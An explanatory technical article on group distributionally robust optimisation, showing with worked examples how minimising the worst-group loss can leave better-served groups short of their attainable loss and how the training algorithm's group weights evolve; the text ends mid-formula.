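# Why Group DRO Can Stop Improving Groups That Already Do Well, and What That Costs

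## Background: groups, losses and the worst-group objective

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains machine-learning models on data that fall into known groups, such as languages, hospitals or kinds of photograph. It lowers the error on whichever group the model currently handles worst, whereas standard training lowers the average error over all examples. According to *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026), its uses include healthcare, where a model can be less accurate for some patients than for others; recommendation systems; and language models that face a new mix of topics after training.

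### Loss and gradient descent

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. For a model that predicts a quantity, a common loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, so predicting 3 when the true value is 5 gives a loss of 4. Training searches for parameters that make the loss small.

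The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and each step moves the parameters a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size, a small positive number. The steps repeat until the parameters stop changing, which happens where the gradient is zero.

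That place need not be the best one. DS100, a data-science course at Berkeley, gives the example of a curve with its lowest point near $\theta = 5.33$ and a second, shallower dip near 2.4. A search that starts at 4 reaches the lowest point, but one that starts at 3 and takes small steps stops in the shallow dip, because the slope is zero there too. The shallow dip is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves on it, though a large one would. Some losses are convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, and for these every local optimum is also a global one. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex. In either case, gradient descent responds only to the slope of the quantity it minimises, so its result depends on which quantity is chosen.

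### A rare group behind a good average

Models are usually trained to minimise the mean loss over all training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or average-loss training. A test with photographs of birds shows how it can go wrong.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either ocean and lake or forest. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background is a strong clue to the answer, although it has nothing to do with what kind of bird is in the picture. Bird and background together define four groups, whose sizes Roder and Schweighofer (2026) give in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*:

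| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

A rule that classified images by background alone would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%, but wrong on every image in the two small groups.

Real networks do better than that rule, but the pattern is similar. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on the average loss until it classified every training image correctly. On new photographs, it was right 97.3% of the time on average but 60.0% of the time on its worst group. The average counts each group in proportion to its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a model could get all of them wrong and its average accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point.

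The problem persists in newer models. In Roder and Schweighofer's 2026 rerun of the test, average-loss training reached 93.6% accuracy overall, counting every test photograph equally, and 74.9% on the worst group. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, without training it on the birds, and prompted it to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group, though that gap could have causes other than the background.

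### Group loss, attainable loss and excess loss

The group loss $L_g(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on the examples in group $g$. The worst-group loss is the largest group loss, $\max_g L_g(\theta)$.

Lecture slides from Stanford CS221's *Machine learning* have an example small enough to work by hand. Group A has two data points $(x, y)$, (1, 4) and (2, 8). Group B has four, (5, 5), (6, 6), (7, 7) and (8, 8). The model predicts $wx$, a straight line through the origin with slope $w$, and has no access to the group labels. At $w = 1$ the line passes through every point of B, so B's group loss is 0. A's group loss is the mean of $(1-4)^2$ and $(2-8)^2$, which is 22.5, and this is the worst-group loss. The average loss over all six points is only 7.5.

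The attainable loss of a group is the lowest loss that the same class of model could reach if that group were the only concern:

$$L_g^* = \min_\theta L_g(\theta)$$

*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) also defines it as the best performance on each group in isolation. In the six-point example it is 0 for both groups, since a slope of 4 fits A perfectly and a slope of 1 fits B perfectly.

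Other groups are hard whatever the model does. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, construct a case with two groups of numbers. In the first group every number is 0.1. In the second each number is 0 or 1, as if from the toss of a fair coin. The model must give one estimate for both groups, may choose only 0.3 or 0.6, and incurs the squared error. The group losses come out as follows:

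| Estimate | Loss, constant group | Loss, coin-toss group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The attainable loss for each group is the smallest number in its column, which is 0.04 for the constant group and 0.26 for the coin-toss group. Nearly all of the 0.26 is noise, because even the ideal estimate of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25.

A group's excess loss, which Agarwal and Zhang call regret, is its loss minus its attainable loss, $L_g(\theta) - L_g^*$. It measures how much a better choice of parameters could reduce the group's loss. For the estimate 0.3, the excess loss is 0 on the constant group and 0.03 on the coin-toss group. The coin-toss group has about seven times the loss of the constant group, but a better estimate could barely reduce it.

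Attainable loss depends on the class of models. If the model could give any estimate, the two attainable losses would be 0 and 0.25.

### The objective and its guarantee

Group DRO minimises the worst-group loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

In the six-point example, average-loss training gives a slope of about 1.1, where group A's loss is about 21 and group B's is 0.3. Group DRO gives a slope of 1.58, where both losses are about 14.6. (The slides list 15.59, but calculating from the six points gives 14.6.) Group A's loss falls and group B's rises, and because B is larger, the average loss doubles from 7.3 to 14.6.

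The same objective is also a game between the model and an adversary. The model's parameters come first. The adversary then chooses the mixture of groups on which the model will face its test, by giving each group a weight $q_g$. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. The adversary wants the loss high and the training procedure wants it low:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_q \; \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

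The two formulas have the same value because a weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest one, and the adversary can reach that maximum by putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss. At slope 1 in the example, equal weights on A and B give a loss of 11.25, while full weight on A gives 22.5. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains this geometrically: the adversary's problem is a linear program, so it has an optimum at a corner of the set of permitted weights.

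For convex losses, the order of play makes no difference. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the group DRO solution then also minimises the ordinary weighted loss for some fixed mixture. In the six-point example that mixture is about 81% A and 19% B, and a trainer who knew those weights in advance would not need the adversary. If the losses are not convex, such a mixture may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a two-point counterexample in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

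The guarantee follows directly from the game. For every mixture $q$ of the groups,

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

If a model's worst-group loss is 14.6, its loss on any future mixture of A and B is at most 14.6. The worst-group loss gives such a bound for every model, and group DRO minimizes that bound. This doesn't require knowing the future mixture, which is the method's main attraction for a model that will be used in unfamiliar conditions.

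The bound covers only mixtures of the groups in the training data. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the two rare groups from the bird training set, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, below the 33.4% of average-loss training. The bound also applies to loss, whereas practitioners usually care about accuracy, which gradient descent can't optimize directly because it changes in jumps. Finally, the bound requires the error on a mixture to be the weighted average of the groups' errors. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) points out that the guarantee over mixtures no longer holds when the error measure is a ratio of two averages.

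### Origins of the method

The motivation came partly from fairness. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues considered services such as speech recognition, where people with a minority accent get more errors, give up on the product and so contribute less data to the next version. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. Average-loss training amplified small random differences between them, and after 500 rounds of retraining the data contained almost nobody from one of the groups. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed minimising the worst loss over all distributions close to the observed data. Given a lower limit on the size of the smallest group, this bounds every group's loss even when nobody knows who belongs to which group. They linked the idea to the philosopher John Rawls's difference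 principle, which favours arrangements that make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

Named groups make the problem more tractable, because the adversary can no longer build a test distribution out of the most unusual individual examples. Hu and colleagues used groups this way in 2018 for shifts in label frequency. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to topics in text. A language model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). When reviews made up only 10% of the training text and news the rest, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. The paper's method cut that by 5.5 points. Unlike plain group DRO, it capped how far the adversary could raise any topic's share and measured each topic's loss relative to the best possible model for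 that topic (an excess loss).

Sagawa and colleagues then brought group DRO to large neural networks, for which it at first did little. A network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss left on any group, so there is no worst group to work on. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. The remedy was stronger regularisation, that is, measures that keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly, such as a penalty on large parameters or an early end to training. With those settings tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy compared as follows:

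| Task | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 66.4% | 77.7% |

These gains of 10 to 40 percentage points were the evidence for the method in 2019, but they depend on tuning. Sagawa and colleagues chose when to stop training based on worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Roder and Schweighofer used overall accuracy instead and found a gain of about seven points on the bird data.

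All of these figures describe the worst group. The other groups affect the objective only if they become the worst, and in training they can end up with no weight at all. In *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026), the groups are four versions of a speech-learning task. When the researchers removed a term that spreads the weight among the versions, the hardest one received all of it. The objective also doesn't measure how well the other groups do. If one model has group losses of 3 and 1 and another has 3 and 2.9, they score equally on this objective, although the second group does far better with the first model.

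## Why the gradient of a maximum ignores every group but the worst

In group DRO, gradient descent uses the gradient of the worst-group loss, which usually comes from one group alone. If training reaches a model with group losses of 3 and 2.9, the gradient may therefore not move it toward one with losses of 3 and 1.

### One worst group

Write $F(\theta) = \max_g L_g(\theta)$ for the worst-group loss, and suppose that group 1 has a loss of 3 and group 2 a loss of 1. Both losses change continuously with the parameters, so a small enough step cannot close the gap between them, and group 1 is still the worst group afterwards. For all parameters close to the current ones, $F$ and $L_1$ are therefore the same function, and they have the same gradient:

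$$\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla L_1(\theta)$$

Boyd's Stanford lecture slides, *Subgradients*, give this rule for convex functions, but the argument requires only smoothness. Group 2 does not appear on the right-hand side, so $\nabla F$ would be the same even if a tiny change of parameters could take that group's loss from 1 to 0.

In the six-point example, group A's loss is $2.5(w-4)^2$ and group B's is $43.5(w-1)^2$. At $w = 1.2$, the losses are 19.6 for A and 1.74 for B, and the gradients are −14 and 17.4. Group DRO uses only A's gradient, because A has the higher loss, so it increases $w$. Average-loss training weights A by one third and B by two thirds, which gives a gradient of about +6.9, so it decreases $w$.

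The other groups' losses can still change as a side effect. A step of size $\eta$ down group 1's gradient changes group 2's loss by approximately

$$-\eta \, \nabla L_2(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_1(\theta)$$

Group 2 improves along with group 1 if their gradients point in similar directions, gets worse if they point in opposite directions, and stays the same if they are at right angles. These side effects can be large because the groups share most of a neural network's parameters. But they stop when group 1's gradient reaches zero, because the dot product of the two gradients is then zero, however steep group 2's loss is.

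### Tied groups

Groups often tie for worst, since pushing down the largest loss tends to bring it level with the next. An active group is one whose loss equals the current maximum. Take a short step of length $t$ in some direction $d$. Each group's loss changes by about $t \, \nabla L_g \cdot d$, and the new maximum belongs to whichever active group rose the most or fell the least:

$$F(\theta + t d) \approx F(\theta) + t \max_{g \text{ active}} \nabla L_g(\theta) \cdot d$$

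To this approximation, a step therefore lowers the worst-group loss only if it lowers every active group's loss. Inactive groups have no effect, as before.

At a tie, $F$ generally has a kink, where it has a set of gradients instead of a single one. This set is the convex hull of the active groups' gradients, meaning all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For two gradients, it is the line segment between them. When the losses are convex, every member of the set is a subgradient, which is the slope of a line or flat surface that touches $F$ at the current point and never rises above $F$.

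In the six-point example, the groups tie at $w = 1.58$, where the gradients are −12.1 for A and 50.5 for B. Every number between these two is a subgradient of $F$, including zero. If the losses are convex, this means that $w = 1.58$ minimises $F$, because Boyd shows that a point is a minimum exactly when zero is a subgradient there, and that otherwise $F$ decreases in some direction.

Finding that direction takes some care, because a step against the gradient of one tied group can raise the maximum. Boyd's example is $|x_1| + 2|x_2|$, which is the largest of the four linear functions $\pm x_1 \pm 2x_2$. At the point (1, 0), two of these tie. A step of 0.1 against the gradient of $x_1 + 2x_2$ leads to (0.9, −0.2), where the maximum has risen from 1 to 1.3. The step does reduce the distance to the minimum at (0, 0) from 1 to 0.92, so small steps of this kind eventually get there, but they zigzag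 and take longer. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual comparison, in which coming within $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps for a convex function with kinks and $1/\epsilon$ for a smooth one.

### What must hold where training stops

The losses of neural networks are not convex, so a zero in the convex hull no longer proves that a point is a minimum. The reverse still holds, as Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove in their Theorem 1. Let there be finitely many groups with differentiable losses, and let $\theta^*$ be a local minimum of the worst-group loss. Then there are weights $\lambda_g \ge 0$, summing to one, for which

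$$\sum_g \lambda_g \nabla L_g(\theta^*) = 0$$

The proof is by contradiction.

1. Let $A$ be the convex hull of the group gradients at $\theta^*$, and suppose that it does not contain zero.
2. Let $u$ be the point of $A$ nearest to zero. Then $u \cdot x \ge \|u\|^2 > 0$ for every $x$ in $A$. If some $x$ gave a smaller product, a short move from $u$ towards $x$ would stay inside $A$ and end closer to zero than $u$, which is impossible.
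3. Every group's gradient is in $A$, so $u \cdot \nabla L_g \ge \|u\|^2$ for every group. A short step from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^* - tu$ therefore lowers every group's loss by at least about $t\|u\|^2$.
4. If every loss falls, the largest falls too, so $\theta^*$ was not a local minimum.

Słowik and Bottou build $A$ from all the groups. The same proof works with the active groups alone, because the inactive ones are too far below the maximum to overtake it in a short step. This gives a stronger result, in which only active groups have weight. The theorem also survives if a constant is subtracted from each group's loss, as in excess loss, because constants have no gradient. (They do change which groups are active.)

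*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proves an earlier version of the theorem by minimising an extra variable $M$ subject to $L_g(\theta) \le M$ for every group. The weights $\lambda_g$ are the Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much each constraint matters at the solution. This proof requires technical conditions on the constraints that Słowik and Bottou's proof does not need.

In the six-point example, the weights are the mixture of 81% A and 19% B from the previous section, since $0.81 \times (-12.1)$ and $0.19 \times 50.5$ cancel up to rounding. Both groups affect the solution, and neither can improve without the other getting worse.

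Now suppose that only group 1 is active. The mixture then contains only one gradient, so $\lambda_1 = 1$ and the condition becomes $\nabla L_1(\theta^*) = 0$. This condition doesn't determine whether the other groups' losses are at their best possible values or far from them.

### Two groups with separate parameters

A small example makes the consequence concrete. A model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$. Group 1's loss depends only on $u$ and group 2's only on $v$:

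$$L_1 = 0.6 + (u-1)^2, \qquad L_2 = (v-2)^2$$

At $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, the model reaches both attainable losses, 0.6 and 0, so there is no conflict between the groups.

Suppose training starts at $u = v = 0$, where the losses are 1.6 for group 1 and 4 for group 2. Group 2 is worst, so training changes only $v$ until group 2's loss falls to 1.6, at $v \approx 0.74$. The groups then alternate as the worst, and with small steps their losses fall together. Training ends when both losses reach 0.6, at $u = 1$ and $v \approx 1.23$, because group 1's loss can go no lower. Group 2's gradient is still −1.55, but lowering its loss further would leave group 1 as the worst group and $F$ at 0.6. Although the groups are tied, the only weighted average of their gradients that equals zero puts all the weight on group 1.

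If training instead starts at $u = 0$ and $v = 1.5$, the initial losses are 1.6 and 0.25. Group 1 has the higher loss throughout, so training moves $u$ to 1 and never changes $v$, and group 2's loss stays at 0.25.

| Starting point | Final losses, group DRO | Final losses, average-loss training |
|---|---|---|
| $u = 0$, $v = 0$ | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0 |
| $u = 0$, $v = 1.5$ | 0.6 and 0.25 | 0.6 and 0 |

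In both group DRO runs, the worst-group objective stops changing even though group 2 could still improve without making any other group worse. Average-loss training does better here because group 2's gradient always contributes to the update. Under group DRO, group 2 keeps whatever loss it happened to have when it last stopped being the worst group, because once $u$ is 1, any $v$ between about 1.23 and 2.77 gives the same worst-group loss of 0.6.

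The step size also affects where group 2 ends. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at zero, the eleventh step carries $v$ past the tie, and group 2 ends at 0.43. With $\eta = 0.01$ the overshoot is smaller, and group 2 ends between 0.576 and 0.6. The larger step size leaves group 2 somewhat better off in this example, but only because it happens to overshoot further.

### Floor, dip or conflict

A flat worst-group loss can have different causes, and they call for different responses.

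In the example above, the worst group's loss has reached its floor, the attainable loss for that group, so no other model of the same class could have a lower worst-group loss. Group DRO has fully met its own objective, and only the other groups can still improve. Słowik and Bottou call a closely related case "the most concerning scenario". In that case, one group dominates because the model does poorly on it even when trained for that group only, and they conclude that group DRO cannot help. A difference in floors between groups, whatever its cause, is enough to produce this outcome.

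The worst group may instead be in a dip, a poor local minimum like the shallow one in the Berkeley course's curve. Suppose group 1's loss had a second valley at $u = 4$, where the loss is 0.1. Training from $u = v = 0$ would still stop in the nearer valley with losses of 0.6 and 0.6, and the gradients would look the same. But the worst-group loss could now fall to 0.1, so the dip holds back both groups. Training from a different starting point might avoid it. To tell a dip from a floor, one can train the model on the worst group alone, from several starting points. If any run reaches a lower loss, the group was not at its floor. If none does, a floor is more likely, though all the runs may have missed a better valley.

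Changing the group weights could in principle also help a model escape a local minimum, because a minimum for one mixture of groups need not be a minimum for another. Słowik and Bottou judge that this does not happen in practice, since neural-network training usually follows a path of slowly falling loss without jumping between valleys. Reweighting also cannot give more weight to a group that already has all of it.

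In a real conflict, the tied groups each have a nonzero gradient and the gradients cancel. Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, give a minimal example with losses $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. At $\theta = \frac{1}{2}$ both losses are 0.125 and their gradients are $\frac{1}{2}$ and $-\frac{1}{2}$. They call this a conflict equilibrium and treat it as a failure, because in their problems one objective, such as accuracy, matters more than another, such as a small network. Between groups with equal claims, such a point is an ordinary compromise, and the six-point example ends at one.

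When the worst groups conflict, a third group can still stop improving. Suppose we add a group with loss $(v-2)^2$ to Varam and AlHajri's example and start it at $v = 1.8$. Its loss is 0.04, well below 0.125, so it never becomes active and $v$ never moves. The two tied groups reach a fair compromise, but the third misses an improvement that would not have raised their losses.

### Weak and full Pareto efficiency

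One model dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and strictly better for at least one. A model is Pareto-efficient, a term from economics, if no other model dominates it. It is weakly Pareto-efficient if no other model is strictly better for every group, which is a much easier condition to meet. In the separate-parameter example, the model with losses of 0.6 and 0.25 is weakly Pareto-efficient because no model gets group 1's loss below 0.6. It is still dominated by the model with losses of 0.6 and 0, which does equally well on group 1 and better on group 2.

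Minimising the largest group loss guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no other model is strictly better for every group. If one were, its largest loss would be smaller, and the original model would not be the minimiser. But another model could tie with the minimiser on the worst group and be better on other groups, because its largest loss would be no smaller.

If $\theta^*$ is the only model with the smallest worst-group loss, no other model dominates it. A model that dominated $\theta^*$ would have no higher loss on any group, so its worst-group loss would be no higher either. It would then be a second minimiser, which contradicts uniqueness. Lin and colleagues state both results in a more general form, in which each objective is multiplied by its own weight before taking the maximum.

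When the group losses are convex, the worst-group loss can still have several minimisers, and some may not be Pareto-efficient. In the separate-parameter example, both losses are convex, but $u = 1$, $v = 1.5$ minimises their maximum without being efficient, because $L_1$ is flat in the direction of $v$. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) is therefore wrong to state that convex group losses make any minimiser of the worst-group loss Pareto-efficient. The claim does hold if every group's loss curves upwards in every direction, because the maximum then has only one lowest point. Tanji and colleagues assume this stronger property (strong convexity) when they analyse their own algorithms.

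The error matters because it makes a useful safeguard look redundant. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) minimized the worst-group loss among Pareto-efficient models only, to rule out what they call unnecessary harm. Tanji and colleagues report that later work dropped this restriction on the grounds that minimizing the worst-group loss ensures efficiency anyway. In the separate-parameter example, the restriction leaves only $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, while every $v$ from 1.23 to 2.77 is acceptable without it.

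Equal losses don't show that a model is efficient. Martinez and colleagues plot a simulated problem with two groups in which closing the remaining gap requires making the better-served group worse without helping the other. Group DRO reaches a similar result from $u = v = 0$, where both groups finish at 0.6. An auditor who checked only for equal performance would find nothing wrong with that model. Słowik, Bottou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation*, warn against this misuse, which lowers performance on the other groups to match the hardest one.

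The group gradients can sometimes show whether a solution is efficient. A model is Pareto-stationary if some mixture of these gradients is zero, as in Theorem 1. Lin and colleagues note that every Pareto-efficient model is Pareto-stationary, but that stationarity proves efficiency only if the losses are convex and every group has positive weight in the mixture. With convex losses, a stationary model minimises the average of the losses under the same weights. If those weights are all positive, any model that dominated it would have a lower average, which is impossible. The six-point solution passes this test with weights of 0.81 and 0.19, but the stalled model does not, because one of its weights is 0.

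A point is Pareto stationary whenever any group's gradient is zero, because putting all the weight on that group makes the weighted sum of gradients zero. This also affects methods designed to improve every objective together. The multiple gradient descent algorithm, for instance, finds the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients and steps in the opposite direction. If one group's loss is at its minimum, that vector is zero and the algorithm stops, however much the other groups could still improve.

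A unique minimiser can still leave a group with more error than necessary. The regularisation that Sagawa and colleagues needed to make group DRO work on large networks is often a penalty on large parameters, which makes the minimiser unique when the losses are convex. If we add $0.01(u^2 + v^2)$ to both losses in the separate-parameter example, the minimiser has the smallest $v$ that keeps group 2 from becoming the worst, which is about 1.23. Group 2 therefore ends at a loss of about 0.6, even if training starts at $v = 2$, where its loss was zero. This solution is Pareto-efficient for the penalised losses but not for the errors that users would experience. Average-loss training with the same penalty and equal-sized groups leaves group 2 at a loss of about 0.0015.

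Even when its solution is fully efficient, Group DRO can give up a large gain for one group to avoid a small loss for another. Suppose both groups share one parameter, with losses of $0.6 + (w-1)^2$ and $(w-1.5)^2$. Group DRO has a unique solution at $w = 1$, where the losses are 0.6 and 0.25. At $w = 1.1$ they are 0.61 and 0.16, so group 2 would gain nine times what group 1 would lose. This is typical when the worst group is at its minimum loss. Near a smooth minimum, that group's loss grows with the square of the distance moved, while the other group's gain is roughly proportional to the distance, so a small move barely hurts the worst group. Group DRO still rules out the move, however much the other group would gain, because it raises the worst group's loss.

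### A solution that no fixed mixture reaches

As Sagawa and colleagues' two-point counterexample showed, a fixed mixture of groups cannot always replace group DRO when the losses are not convex. Theorem 1 still supplies a mixture whose gradient is zero at the group DRO solution, but that solution can be a peak of the mixture's loss instead of a valley. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two functions of one parameter:

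$$C_1(w) = \tanh(1+w) + \epsilon w^2, \qquad C_2(w) = \tanh(1-w) + \epsilon w^2$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that gives each loss a lowest point. (Both losses are negative for some $w$, but adding 1 to each would fix that and change nothing else.) At $w = 0$ both losses are 0.76. Increasing $w$ from there raises $C_1$ and decreasing it raises $C_2$, so $w = 0$ minimises the maximum.

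The gradients at $w = 0$ are 0.42 and −0.42, so only equal weights make them cancel. But both loss curves bend downwards there, which makes $w = 0$ a local maximum of their average. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, gradient descent on the equal mixture from a point just to the right of zero moves to about $w = 2.8$, where the losses are about 1.07 and −0.87. The average has fallen from 0.76 to 0.10, while the worst loss has risen by 0.31.

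One advantage of the worst-group objective is the range of trade-offs it can reach. Lin and colleagues explain that weighted averages miss every efficient trade-off on the non-convex parts of the Pareto front (the set of loss combinations that efficient models achieve), while a weighted maximum can reach them all. In the tanh example, the worst-group minimiser is also unique, so it is fully Pareto-efficient, and average-loss training with fixed weights would never settle on it.

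How often this happens in large networks is uncertain. If every group's loss curves upwards at the solution, so does every mixture of those losses, and the solution is a local minimum of the right mixture. Słowik and Bottou expect this to be usual in networks with many more parameters than they need, because training tends to follow paths where the loss is nearly flat except in a few directions, where it curves upwards. They add that settling the question would take more evidence and a formal theory.

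## How group weights change during training

The worst-group objective depends only on the highest group loss, but the usual training algorithm doesn't immediately ignore the other groups. It keeps a weight for each group, starting with equal weights and shifting them a little at every step. A group that is doing well therefore loses its influence gradually, and how much it improves in the meantime depends on the algorithm's settings.

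### The online algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues repeat four operations:

1. Choose one of the $m$ groups at random, all with the same probability, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss $\ell$ on the example: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q \ell)$.
3. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to one again.
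4. Move the parameters against the example's gradient, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell$.

The step sizes for the weights, $\eta_q$, and the parameters, $\eta_\theta$, are set separately. Each group is equally likely to be drawn regardless of its size, so in the bird data the rarest group, waterbirds on land, comes up as often as the most common one.

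Losses are never negative, so drawing a group never lowers its weight. Its weight falls when another group's weight increases and the division in step 3 scales all the weights down. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, a loss of 1.0 multiplies a weight by 1.010 and a loss of 0.6 multiplies it by 1.006. This small difference compounds over repeated updates.

An earlier algorithm by Oren, Sagawa and colleagues picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings, so they switched to the gradual update. In practice they process examples in batches, and training time is within 5% of that of ordinary gradient descent.

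### Two groups with a constant gap

The arithmetic is simplest in the full-batch version, which uses every group's loss at every step. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write out a close relative that draws one example from each group per step. Repeated multiplication adds up the exponents, so a group's weight depends on the sum of all its past losses:

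$$q_g \propto \exp\Big(\eta_q \sum_{\text{past steps}} L_g\Big)$$

Suppose that there are two groups, that the weight step is 0.01, and that group 2's loss stays 0.4 below group 1's. The ratio of group 2's weight to group 1's then shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.004}$ at each step, and after $t$ steps

$$q_2 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.004\,t}}$$

A step that gives a group a weight of 1 counts as one full step for that group, and a step that gives it a weight of 0.4 counts as 0.4 of a step.

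| Steps | Weight of group 2 | Full steps received so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 45 |
| 250 | 27% | 95 |
| 500 | 12% | 141 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 169 |
| 2,000 | 0.03% | 173 |

The last column levels off because the weights form a series with a finite sum, approximately

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{dt}{1+e^{0.004\,t}} = \frac{\ln 2}{0.004} \approx 173$$

However long training continues, group 2 never gets more than about 173 full steps, and half of them come in the first 220 training steps. With fixed equal weights, it would have received 1,000 full steps by training step 2,000. If there are $m$ groups and all but the worst have a loss 0.4 lower than the worst group's, the better groups share a total of $\ln m / 0.004$ full steps, which is 64 each when there are ten groups.

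Sagawa and colleagues choose one group at a time. With two groups, this makes the weights shift half as fast on average, but group 2 also gets a parameter step only half the time, so its total is still about 173.

The length of training therefore matters a great deal. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 images, which makes one pass through the bird data about 38 steps. After one pass, the length of their early-stopping runs, group 2 in this example would still have 46% of the weight. Their standard runs lasted 300 passes, or more than 11,000 steps, and nearly all of those would come after group 2 had lost its influence. (The gap would have to last that long, which it does not if the network fits every training example.)

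Some versions save computation by drawing less data from groups with low weight. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, sample one group at each step, with probability equal to the group's weight, and then take a parameter step without scaling it by the weight. At a weight of 1.8%, group 2 would be drawn about once in 55 steps. To compensate for rare draws, they divide the loss by the group's probability before updating its weight, so one draw with a loss of 0.6 would raise group 2's weight by about 40%. Such jumps make the weights noisy, and they used a more stable variant in their experiments.

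### The ratio of the two step sizes

Group 2's gain from its 173 full steps depends on how far each step moves the parameters. Doubling $\eta_\theta$ doubles this distance, and doubling $\eta_q$ halves the number of full steps. If both step sizes are small, they affect group 2's final performance only through their ratio $\rho = \eta_\theta / \eta_q$.

The example with separate parameters shows this exactly. Group 1's loss is $0.6 + (u-1)^2$ and group 2's is $(v-2)^2$. Set $u = 1$, so that group 1 is already at its floor of 0.6, and start with equal weights. At each step, group 2's loss falls by about $4\eta_\theta q_2 L_2$, and the logarithm of $q_2/q_1$ changes by $\eta_q(L_2 - 0.6)$. Dividing the first rate by the second removes time from the problem, and integrating gives an equation for group 2's final loss:

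$$L_2^{\text{end}} - 0.6 \ln L_2^{\text{end}} = L_2^{\text{start}} - 0.6 \ln L_2^{\text{start}} + 4\rho \ln 2$$

The final loss is the solution below 0.6. For two starting points, it comes out as follows:

| Method | Final loss from a start at 0.25 | Final loss from a start at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Weights, $\rho = 0.01$ | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| Weights, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.13 | 0.003 |
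| Weights, $\rho = 1$ | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

When training starts at 0.25, group 2 is never the worst group. If the weights move a hundred times as fast as the parameters, group 2 hardly improves, much as under the exact maximum. If they move at the same speed, group 2 nearly reaches its attainable loss before its weight gets close to zero.

More surprisingly, group 2 in the last column starts with the higher loss but ends with the lower one. While it was the worst group, its accumulated losses gave it a lot of weight. After its loss fell below 0.6, it kept most of that weight and went on improving until the totals evened out. The algorithm can therefore avoid a stall that following the exact maximum would cause, but only for a group that has been the worst for long enough.

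Tuning may determine the ratio without anyone considering these groups. In their image experiments, Sagawa and colleagues set the parameter step to the largest value that kept training stable, which ranged from 0.001 down to 0.00001. With a fixed weight step, $\rho$ varies a hundredfold over that range. The same ratio can also have different effects in different networks, because the effect depends on the size of the gradients. *STaR-DRO* (2026) lists the weight step and smoothing among several settings that move the weights between uniform, selective and over-concentrated.

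### When groups share parameters

In a neural network, a group with almost no weight still changes as the others train. One full-batch step changes group 2's loss by approximately

$$-\eta_\theta \left( q_2 \|\nabla L_2\|^2 + q_1 \nabla L_1 \cdot \nabla L_2 \right)$$

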